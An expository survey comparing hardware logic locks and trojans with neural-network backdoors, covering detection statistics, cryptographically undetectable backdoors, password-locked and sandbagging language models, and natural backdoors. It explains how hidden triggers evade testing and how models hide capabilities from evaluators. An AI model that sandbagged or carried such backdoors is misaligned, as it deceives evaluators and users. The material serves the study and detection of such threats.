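The proof assumes that the solver's queries are typical inputs, which need not be true. If all the wrong keys failed on the same single input, γ would be tiny, but the solver would find that input and finish in one query. To resist the attack, a lock needs errors that are rare and that occur on different inputs for different keys. As a side effect, almost every input in a lock like SARLock has a wrong key that makes the chip fail only on that input, so anyone who can load a key can choose where the chip fails.

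Engineers usually worry more about pirates who use approximate keys. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) still lists such keys among the problems of point-function locks, along with attackers who find the lock by examining the netlist. In a contest that Tan and colleagues organised between lock designers and attackers, the designers added a second lock with randomly placed gates to a point-function lock so that approximate keys would cause more errors. Someone hiding a trojan wants the near-perfect behaviour that these designers were trying to remove.

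### The half of a lock that resembles a trojan

In *Logic Locking based Trojans* (2023), Liu, Jayasena and colleagues observed that locks and trojans both introduce an error only when the circuit receives particular inputs. For a lock, these are the inputs whose outputs the wrong key corrupts, and for a trojan, they are the inputs that match its trigger.

The paper divides point-function locks and their relatives into two parts. A modification unit changes the circuit's output for a few input patterns, and a restore unit undoes the change if the key is right. For example, one such design could make the AND gate output 1 instead of 0 on the input (1, 0). The restore unit would compare each input with the key and flip the output when they match. With the right key, (1, 0), the two changes cancel and the gate works on all four inputs. With the wrong key (0, 1), the output stays wrong on (1,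 0) and also becomes wrong on (0, 1).

The modification unit on its own gives a circuit that works everywhere except on the chosen pattern, where it always fails, just as a circuit with a hardware trojan does. An attacker who models a trojan on a lock can list every input that will activate it. Conventional hardware trojans often respond to a combination of rare signals inside the circuit, and finding every input that produces the combination can be intractable, so such a trojan might be activated by accident.

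The researchers called these trojans TroLL and measured how often different kinds of tests found them. They simulated two cryptographic circuits (DES and SHA-256) and a 32-bit multiplier, and made 100 trojans for each circuit and trigger length. A 12-bit trigger requires 12 of the input bits to have particular values. The table gives the share of trojans detected, averaged over the three circuits.

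| Detection method | 8-bit trigger | 12-bit | 16-bit | 20-bit | 24-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100% | 93% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Tests aimed at rare internal signals | 72% | 25% | 3% | under 1% | 0% |
| The same tests adapted to TroLL | 100% | 100% | 70% | 10% | under 1% |
| Search based on the SAT attack | 100% | 84% | 22% | 2% | under 1% |

Random sampling found every trojan with an 8-bit trigger and none with a 24-bit trigger. With 16-bit triggers, it found 31% of the trojans in DES and 33% in SHA-256 but only 10% in the multiplier. Adapting the tests to TroLL raised detection from 25% to 100% for 12-bit triggers and from 3% to 70% for 16-bit triggers, but every method missed nearly all the trojans with 24-bit triggers.

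The tests aimed at rare signals did worse than chance. They came from *MERO*, a 2009 method that repeatedly activates a circuit's least likely internal signals, on the theory that a trojan's trigger uses them. The theory holds for conventional trojans, and *MERO* matched or beat the coverage of random patterns with about 85% fewer tests. TroLL triggers don't depend on those signals, so targeting them produced the wrong test inputs.

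The SAT-based search is a better test of the analogy. Lock researchers already knew that the SAT attack defeats locks with many errors per key but works poorly against point functions. If trojans modelled on those locks share this property, a detector built from the attack should also become less effective as the trigger gets longer. It did, and even with up to 48 hours for each trojan it performed only about as well as random sampling. The researchers expected this, since the solver can do no better against a strong point-function lock than pick inputs more or less at random. However, this prediction was from one kind of circuit to another, and a trained network differs more from a locked circuit than these trojans do.

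### How many random tests it takes

The decline in the first row of the table follows from a short calculation that works for chips and models alike. Let ε be the probability that one random test activates the hidden behaviour. A test misses it with probability 1 − ε, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

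If a wrong key corrupts one pattern in 2^20, then ε = 1/1,048,576. A thousand random tests find an error with probability 0.00095, or about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance, the tester must choose n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3.0/ε ≈ 3.1 million.

A tester who could try the patterns without repeating any would need at most 1.05 million tests. But if a trigger uses 20 bits of a 256-bit input, the tester doesn't know which 20 bits to vary.

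The TroLL paper does not state how many random tests it used, but a rough estimate is 15,000. With that many tests, the formula predicts detection rates of 97%, 20%, 1.4% and 0.1% for triggers of 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, close to the averages in the table.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up the problem for models in almost the same way. Wu and Hilton drew inputs at random and turned off random word choice, so that the model, like a circuit, always gave the same output for the same input. If a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no case of it. The tester sees no cases whether the true probability is one in 10^10 or one in 10^20. The argument is the same whether gates or weights produce the output.

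When a model samples its words at random, a triggered prompt may produce the hidden behaviour only some of the time. If it does so with probability s, the chance of seeing the behaviour in one test falls from ε to εs, and the tester needs 1/s times as many tests. A backdoor that works half the time therefore takes twice as many tests to find as one that always works, although it is also less useful to the attacker.

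The time and computation each test takes matter as much as the formula. A chip that can process a million inputs a second gets through 3.1 million in about three seconds, so a 20-bit trigger offers little protection once a fast physical chip is available. Running 3.1 million prompts through a large language model and judging the answers takes far more time and computation. After release, the number of inputs soon exceeds the number tested. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. At ten million prompts a day, a failure with probability 2^−20 would occur about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can supply it on the first day instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

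Test counts illustrate the two differences that Liu, Xie and Srivastava named. In 3.1 million random tests, the tester should expect to trigger the hidden error about three times. If the tester has a trusted copy of the chip, any one of those errors is enough to expose the fault. A network with the 2.03% error rate of their clean network would also make about 64,000 ordinary mistakes, and the tester would have to recognise the three suspicious errors among them.

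The value of ε also depends on where the test inputs come from. A tester who gives a circuit uniformly random bits will eventually reach every pattern. But MNIST contains no printed fours, so for a buyer who tests only with MNIST, ε is zero and P stays at zero however large n becomes. A trained backdoor with an unusual trigger can therefore be harder to detect than the wrong key in the example, which has a definite chance of failing on each test.

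Researchers in both fields have given up blind sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal activity to judge which partly written answers are likely to end in a rare failure, and draw more samples from those. *MERO* uses rare signals inside a circuit to choose its tests. The resemblance suggests that in models, too, a guide that works for one kind of rare failure may do worse than blind sampling for another, as happened with TroLL.

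### One definition for circuits and networks

Much of the case so far comes from a small group of collaborators. Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava co-wrote the 2017 paper on neural trojans, the 2021 paper on locking and the TroLL paper. Michael Zuzak, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with them, also co-wrote the accelerator study. People who design locks will readily notice similarities to locks in other systems, so agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

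Theoretical computer science offers support from elsewhere. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a backdoor without mentioning training or weights. An attacker chooses an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a probability distribution over its inputs. Chance then picks an input x∗ from that distribution to be the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function f∗ that gives a different answer on x∗ but differs from f with probability at most ε on a random input:

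f∗(x∗) ≠ f(x∗) and P(f∗(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

The defender receives either f with a random input or f∗ with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it in advance, they could plant the unusual behaviour in f and remove it to produce f∗, and the defender would have no way to tell the two apart.

A lock like SARLock fits this definition almost perfectly. Let f be a one-output chip with the right key. For every input x∗ except one, some wrong key corrupts the output for x∗ alone, and f∗ is the chip with that key. If the chip has n input bits and all inputs are equally likely, ε = 2^−n. A classifier retrained to respond to a rare picture also fits, with its original weights giving f and its altered weights giving f∗. The definition makes the positive analogy exact, at least for systems where f can be specified.

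Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, a defender can win almost every time if the error rate ε is small enough compared with the variety of functions the attacker may choose from. The defender uses the suspect system's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the input in question, and becomes suspicious if the actual answer differs. The rarer the errors, the less likely they are to spoil the examples from which the defender learns. So although rarity makes a trigger hard to find by random testing, it can help a defender who already has the triggering input.

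That defence may take an impossible amount of computation. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, and a neural network on a digital chip is also a circuit. This result doesn't settle whether the networks that ordinary training produces are easier to defend, as simple decision trees are.

### Rare in one part, common in the whole

When a lock covers only one multiplier or hardware neuron in an accelerator, "one pattern in 2^20" refers to the values that reach that part, not to the pictures the user supplies.

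Let h(x) be the value that reaches the locked part when the network receives picture x. A wrong key k can change the network's output for x only if h(x) is in D(k), the set of values that k corrupts. The share of pictures that meet this condition depends on how often the network produces those values, so the size of D(k) is a poor guide to it.

Suppose the locked part receives a 16-bit number, and a wrong key corrupts only one of the 65,536 possible numbers. Many neurons replace negative sums with zero, so the number might be zero for 40% of pictures. A wrong key that corrupts zero would then affect 40% of the pictures, even though its error rate over all possible numbers is only one in 65,536. It would affect no pictures if it corrupted a number that none of them produce. Between these extremes, a neuron that responds to a feature of cars may send similar values for many different cars,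 and a key that corrupts those values will affect pictures of cars in particular.

Errors that are rare in a single multiplication can become common when the multiplier is used repeatedly. If an accelerator sends a million pairs of numbers through a locked multiplier for each picture, and each pair has an independent 2^−20 chance of producing an error, about 61% of pictures will involve at least one error. Most of these errors may be harmless, since networks tolerate small disturbances.

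Liu and colleagues had used this gap to help chip designers in 2021. They found that the weights of many networks have similar distributions, so a multiplier that runs networks receives some values far more often than others. They measured how much accuracy a network lost when every calculation involving a particular value was wrong. They then designed a lock in which every wrong key corrupts at least one of the most damaging values but leaves most other inputs almost unaffected. With 14 input bits and four protected values, the SAT attack should need about 8,200 queries, half the number of possible inputs. The lock's low average error rate therefore slows key recovery, while a wrong key still visibly damages the programs that run on the chip.

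The accelerator experiments show the same gap from an attacker's side. Xu and colleagues modelled their lock on schemes such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, which they note corrupt only one input in 2^k with a key of k bits. But in the largest network, their wrong keys lowered accuracy by about 8.9 points, so they must have changed the labels of at least 8.9% of the pictures. With ε = 0.089, the formula gives a 95% chance that 33 random tests will include an affected picture.

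## The case against: a wrong key is not itself a trigger

The wrong key in a locked accelerator corresponds to the altered weights of a backdoored model, not to the trigger. The foundry loads the wrong key once, before the sale, and the key stays the same for every picture the chip later processes. Only the pictures change, and a picture of the chosen class sets off the error, so the chosen class corresponds to the trigger. The wrong key does resemble a trigger in that an attacker chooses both and keeps both secret. Errors are also rare in both systems, but two systems can fail equally rarely and still work differently, so this resemblance does not settle which parts correspond.

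The one-gate lock shows the same division. With k = 1 loaded, errors appear and disappear as b changes, while k stays fixed. Xu and colleagues also use "trigger" this way, calling the pictures of the chosen class "trigger inputs".

### The key as one more weight

The mathematics of the accelerator study supports this reading. An ordinary neuron computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In the locked neurons that Xu and colleagues simulated, the result passes through one more function, g, which depends on the key:

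output = g(f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b); k)

With the right key, g returns its input unchanged. With a wrong key, it adds an error to some values. The weights, the bias and the key are all fixed before a picture arrives, and only x₁, x₂ and so on change from picture to picture.

Xu and colleagues treat the key as an extra weight. They freeze the network's ordinary weights and search for the key value that brings the network closest to the behaviour the attacker wants. Backdoor training poses the same kind of problem, but it adjusts the ordinary weights instead of a key. Likewise, in the definitions of divergence, D(k) depends on the key as a model's D depends on its altered weights W′, whereas a trigger is a condition on the input x.

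Someone who knows a backdoor's secret phrase can set off the hidden behaviour at will, while other users will probably never see it. Knowing the trojan key gives no such control, because the key is already in the chip and can't be supplied as an input image. Someone who has never heard of the key can make the accelerator fail by giving it a picture of a frog. Anyone who expected the key to work as a trigger would wrongly conclude that customers without it were safe from the errors.

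A key still differs from an ordinary weight because a lock is designed to have a right key. No weight has a single right value, since training the same network twice from different random starting points gives different weights that work about equally well. Changing the key also gives an attacker far less freedom than retraining the network. These differences limit what an attacker can do with a key, but they don't make the key a trigger.

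The one exception is the copy of the MiG-V processor with an added hardware trojan that could switch keys during operation. Even there, the trojan needed a separate condition to trigger the switch.

### The key as a selector

The rival mapping matches the key with the trigger because both select a behaviour. It has some formal support, since a chip with n input bits and m key bits is also a circuit with n + m input bits, and nothing in the circuit distinguishes the key bits from the rest. A defender of this mapping can argue that if a phrase at the start of a prompt can be a trigger, so can 64 bits on a different set of wires.

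This argument would also make a tampered file of weights a trigger. A program that runs neural networks takes both a picture and a file of weights as inputs, and loading a tampered file changes its behaviour. If that file counted as a trigger, the word would no longer distinguish the alteration from the condition that activates it. To keep the distinction, we have to ask who supplies each value and when.

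Wrong keys are also far more common than backdoor triggers. A lock has only one right key, or a few. With a 64-bit key and one right value, 1 key in about 18 billion billion gives the intended function. A backdoored model behaves as intended on almost every input and does something unwanted only on rare ones. If a tester tried a thousand random keys on a conventional lock, the chip would probably malfunction under all of them. If the tester put a thousand random phrases in front of questions to Khilar's backdoored model, the hidden behaviour would probably never appear.

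Point-function locks weaken this objection, because a chip with a wrong key works on nearly every input. In the point-function version of the AND gate, each of the three wrong keys causes an error only on the input identical to it. With 4 keys and 4 inputs, 3 of the 16 combinations give an error, compared with 6 of 16 in the lock with one XOR and one XNOR gate. With 20-bit keys and inputs, the share of combinations that give an error falls to about one in a million, which looks much more like a backdoor. But the rare event is a match between an input and a wrong key. Once the foundry has fixed the key, the match depends only on the input, so the input is again the trigger.

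### Models that need a password

The best reply is that some models do contain something like a key. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. They wanted to know whether people who test models for dangerous capabilities can bring out abilities a model has but does not show. Few natural cases are known, so they made artificial ones.

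Each model was trained to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it did not. For programming problems, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the weak ones from a 1-billion-parameter model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. Of the examples with weak answers, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one from a list of about forty, such as "Swordfish are the best fish."

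This design resembles a lock more closely than an ordinary backdoor does. One password gives full function, and other phrases leave the model in its poor default state. However, the password corresponds to the *right* key, and the accelerator attack depends on a wrong one. There is also nothing to gain by choosing among the wrong passwords, because the training calls for the same weak answers after all of them. The wrong keys of a lock do different damage, which is what allowed Xu and colleagues to choose the class that failed. (In one variant, Greenblatt and colleagues did add a second password that called for answers of intermediate quality.)

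The researchers tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password in programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, further training on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When they had no good demonstrations and could only mark the model's attempts right or wrong, training still recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak imitation rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

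Some models had a different password for each subject. Training them on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, although the result varied between subjects in the multiple-choice test. In a locked chip, learning the key to one module normally reveals nothing about an independent key elsewhere, so the other modules would stay locked. Using separate passwords had also made the models' locks weaker before this training, especially when the model could not easily tell the subjects apart.

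The password can be almost any feature the model can recognise, not just a phrase, whereas a chip's lock compares particular bits. In another variant, the model answered mathematics problems well when they were in English and poorly when they were in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few demonstrations unlocked it just as easily.

These abilities may have been easy to recover because the researchers hid them late in training. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those that had learned the password from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also caution that an ability hidden for some other reason may depend on context in more complicated ways than on the presence of a single password.

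Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by having people look for locked models among honest ones. A red team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Two were sandbaggers, which hid their true ability in tests unless given a password. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It had wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it got two right.

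A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the model had not been underperforming, did not help. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

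They also distinguish a password-locked model, which underperforms *unless* a condition holds, from backdoor-triggered underperformance, in which a model underperforms *only when* a hidden trigger is present. This distinction marks where the rival mapping reverses. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) includes both kinds, with password locks in eleven models and another model that learned to underperform when it saw a cue that it was being evaluated. The recovery method compares a model's internal activity in about forty pairs of honest and underperforming runs. For the password-locked models, the honest runs include the password, so this method, unlike training on demonstrations, relies on a password that the ordinary tester lacks.

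None of these results shows that a network checks its password as a lock checks a key. According to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers have mostly studied outward behaviour and the recovery of hidden abilities. Training can easily restore the ability without the password, which suggests that these networks resemble locked chips more in behaviour than in mechanism.

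### A key for making triggers

Cryptographers have given the word "key" another meaning in this field. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, such as a bank that orders a model to approve or reject loans. The model seems normal, but the company keeps a secret backdoor key. With this key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

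Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the altered classifier h̃ and produces the key bk. The other takes an input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. This definition separates three things that the comparison with locks tends to run together. The alteration is in the model, the trigger is in x′, and the attacker keeps the key and uses it to make x′. A trojan key in an accelerator is part of the altered system and plays no part in making a picture of a frog.

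Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell its classifier from one that came out of honest training. Suppose an inspector runs a test A that either accepts or rejects a classifier. For every efficient A, the difference

| P(A rejects h̃) − P(A rejects h) |

must be negligible, where h comes from honest training. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much as key length does. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction.

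How strong this guarantee is depends on what the inspector may see. For *black-box undetectability*, the inspector can only submit inputs and observe the answers. For *white-box undetectability*, the inspector also receives the complete model, including every weight, and still cannot tell. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results:

| Models covered | Kind of undetectability | Assumption |
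|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Networks trained with random Fourier features | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in regular grids of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to tell a random network from one in which someone has hidden a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. If an assumption is false, the guarantee that depends on it fails.

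The black-box theorem applies to every kind of classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Without that key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. A trusted copy of the model therefore does not help a tester who can only compare answers, but in a point-function lock with a short input, enough random tests will find the error. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. But the theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to find by inspection.

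The white-box theorems cover much narrower classes of models. One class is networks with random Fourier features, which have one hidden layer that applies a cosine to random combinations of the inputs. Training adjusts only the final layer. The proof that the backdoor works also assumes that inputs are not too close to the boundary between the two answers. The other class is ReLU networks, which replace negative sums with zero and also have a random first layer. Their backdoor can only turn a negative answer into a positive one. In both cases, the attacker tampers with the random numbers but otherwise follows the honest training procedure.

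With random Fourier features, the attacker adds the key itself to the input. Of the three results, this one comes closest to making the key a trigger. The drawback is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and apply it to other inputs.

The key may not even be necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted their backdoors with natural adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a model and that anyone might find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that for the random Fourier features backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who has it. The backdoor remains undetectable under the original definition, but its key does not give the exclusive control one would expect of a key.

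In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a version of the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no evidence of a detectable difference from clean models. This supports the claim that the construction is practical, but it cannot rule out that some other efficient test would detect the backdoor. Only the proof rules that out, and they did not attempt to reproduce the part that connects detection to lattice problems.

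### What the theorems leave open

Most networks in use differ from the ones in the white-box theorems because training adjusts all their layers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* why this makes a proof difficult. If the honest weights are random numbers from a known distribution, a theorem can compare the altered weights with that distribution, but nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of an ordinary trained network.

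Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the initial random weights can survive the training that normally follows. They showed that any network can be rewritten so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. But the rewritten network has a special structure, and they did not prove that an inspector would miss that structure.

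Three papers from 2026 narrow the gap in different ways. Choudhary and colleagues proved a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers, including modern ones with many layers. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in random data, is hard. But the reference model in their comparison is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. They argue that this is fair because the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, under a condition on how confidently the classifier decides. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights no longer come from natural training. The two groups disagree about whether a "clean" model is one that behaves correctly or one that honest training could plausibly have produced. A buyer who expects the original weights has reason to prefer the second, stricter meaning.

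Eggen and colleagues worked with two common types of image classifier and used directions the networks had already learned for telling classes apart. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an inspector without a clean model cannot detect the change. Their method survives several existing defences, but this is weaker evidence than a proof that no efficient test can detect the change.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be random and frozen, and reduce n numbers to a smaller number m. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power then gains an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. If the first layer reduced a million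 numbers to a hundred, this bound would be about 0.01.

Their backdoor also has a different effect, which is to let the key's holder take any input and find a quite different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair with outputs anywhere near as close. This key does give its holder exclusive control, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a model's maker could use it to prove who trained the model.

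Another approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and others used it in 2024 to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. But the method is far from practical, and the honest models in the comparison must also contain scrambled circuits.

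All these theorems concern specially constructed backdoors, so they do not imply that a backdoor learned from tampered training examples, like Khilar's, is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find traces that the tampered examples leave in a model.

### Which cases fit which mapping

Signature-based backdoors can also be turned into something close to a lock. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues to image classifiers and uses it for authentication. A user with the secret key gets proper answers, while one without it gets "garbage". As with a password, the rare valid input gives the intended function, so this system fits the rival mapping better than a harmful backdoor does.

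| | Key as altered weights | Key as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When someone supplies the key | Before use; it then stays fixed | During use, usually with the input |
| What sets off the special behaviour | An input the altered system handles differently | The key, or an input made with it |
| Cases that fit well | The locked accelerators of Xu and colleagues; the MiG-V processor started with one key bit flipped | The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues; authentication in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. All correspond to a right key |
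| Cases that fit partly | Point-function locks in general, if the wrong key stays fixed | The MiG-V copy that changes keys during operation; the random Fourier features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose key causes unwanted behaviour |

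## Whether triggers are designed or discovered

Whether a trigger is designed or discovered involves three separate questions: who chose the trigger condition, who built the mechanism that responds to it, and who knows about it. Someone who builds a hardware trojan chooses which bits will activate it and lays out the gates that check for them, whereas nobody lays out the part of a neural network that responds to a trigger. This difference concerns who built the mechanism, so it doesn't show that all learned triggers have to be discovered. The table applies the three questions to four cases. A poisoned model is one whose training data an attacker has tampered with, and a natural backdoor is one that arises in ordinary training without tampering.

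| | Who chose the condition | Who built the mechanism | Who knows the condition at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hardware trojan | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker |
| Trojan key in a locked accelerator | The attacker, from the classes the network already recognises | The lock's designer, for another purpose, and the network's training | The attacker, approximately |
| Poisoned model | The attacker | Training, on the attacker's examples | The attacker |
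| Natural backdoor | Nobody | Training, on ordinary examples | Nobody |

Only the conventional trojan is designed throughout, though even its maker may not know every input that activates it.

The trojan key is a hardware attack that depends on discovery. The lock and the trained network already exist, and the foundry only searches for a key that makes them interact harmfully. The foundry chooses the class but not which pictures in that class will fail. Hardware can also have faults that nobody chose, as when two key bits made the MiG-V processor leak an encryption key.

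The trigger in a poisoned model is chosen as deliberately as in any hardware trojan. Khilar picked the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and training produced weights that respond to it. A buyer might learn that such a model has a backdoor without learning the phrase, and Khilar considers identifying the trigger harder than detecting the backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Researchers had noticed that scanners for planted backdoors also flagged clean models before *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem systematically. The paper compares the problem to ordinary software, where an attacker can exploit a programmer's honest mistake as well as a planted flaw.

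Their definition of a backdoor does not mention where it came from. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and there must be a fixed transformation g, such as adding a certain patch, that sends most inputs of a victim class to a target class t:

M(g(x)) = t for most x in the victim class.

A person looking at g(x) must still see the original class. The transformation must also work on many inputs, which distinguishes a natural backdoor from the usual adversarial example, where an attacker computes a new perturbation for each image.

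Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. They searched each model for triggers that nobody had planted, guided by the forms of trigger used in 20 published attacks. For the image classifiers, a trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. They searched with a small set of images and measured success on the whole test set. As a check, they ran the method on models with planted backdoors, where it recovered working triggers that mostly looked like the originals.

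The study found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, caused 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures to be classified as the target class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

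Success depended heavily on the form of the trigger. The table shows results for four of the eleven forms tried on 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR10, using the best trigger found for each model. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Form of trigger | Average success | Range over 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
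| Slight warping of lines | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

The highest figure is the least impressive, because "aeroplane" is a reasonable label for a car picture when half of it has been replaced with half an aeroplane. Tao and colleagues did not find that result surprising, and they also concluded that the warping attack has no natural counterpart. The patches are better evidence because a small patch leaves the object plainly visible.

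To find out where natural backdoors come from, Tao and colleagues made triggers that worked on three CIFAR10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one based on picture style succeeded only about half the time on three of the models. This suggests that the shared training data is the main cause, since a quirk of one architecture would not carry over to the rest. The test doesn't show which features of the data are responsible, but the researchers suspect low-level patterns that happen to go with certain classes.

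The failure of one standard defence supports this explanation. The defence removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a planted backdoor uses them. It hardly affected natural backdoors, presumably because they depend on neurons the network uses for ordinary pictures.

The word "natural" can also describe the trigger object itself, which could cause confusion. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for everyday objects that already appear in public picture collections and could serve as triggers. If someone relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", a model trained on those pictures will learn the pencil as a trigger. The pencils were already in the pictures, but a person chose them as the trigger and changed the labels, so the model is poisoned.

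### Whether natural and planted triggers are equally dangerous

Later work has confirmed that natural backdoors exist. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed version of the 2022 study that calls them "inherent backdoors". It covers 54 models, apparently leaving out the two that analyse programs, and still counts 315 backdoors. The 2022 version reported that retraining a model against the triggers could remove its backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the 2024 version reports that retraining removes them only "to some extent". *PELICAN*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, found natural backdoors in models that analyse compiled programs, where the trigger can be a single instruction, though several of the same researchers worked on both projects. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the search to language models for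 source code and also traces the triggers to misleading correlations in clean training data.

The sharpest disagreement with the claim that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones comes from TrojAI, a programme on hidden attacks in AI models run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The practical concern in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is that if clean models contain triggers just like planted ones, a detector that flags a clean model may not be wrong, and the programme's scores would mean little.

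The programme's evaluators took classifiers of traffic signs, some clean and some poisoned, and searched each for a small patch on the sign that would cause a consistent wrong answer. Some patches worked better on poisoned models, but often because the search had found the planted backdoor. Among patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on signs with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. When the evaluators excluded these overlaps, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues therefore call planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack". They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" for weaknesses that nobody planted, because "trojan" implies intent.

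The 80% ceiling is probably specific to those models and patches. The traffic-sign models had been trained, to varying degrees, to resist small disturbances. On normally trained models, *BaDExpert* (2023) reports natural triggers with success rates of 99.2% for CIFAR10 and 99.3% for GTSRB, another traffic-sign dataset. It also gives a reason to think that natural and planted backdoors have something in common inside the network. After further training on deliberately mislabelled pictures, the CIFAR10 model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.2% to 44.8%. The natural trigger still worked 95.3% of the time, even though the backdoor and the model's ordinary skill came from the same clean data.

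Some natural triggers can be found without a computer search. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the model mistake the base for a school. The researchers also tested a real classifier of satellite pictures and found that its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning.

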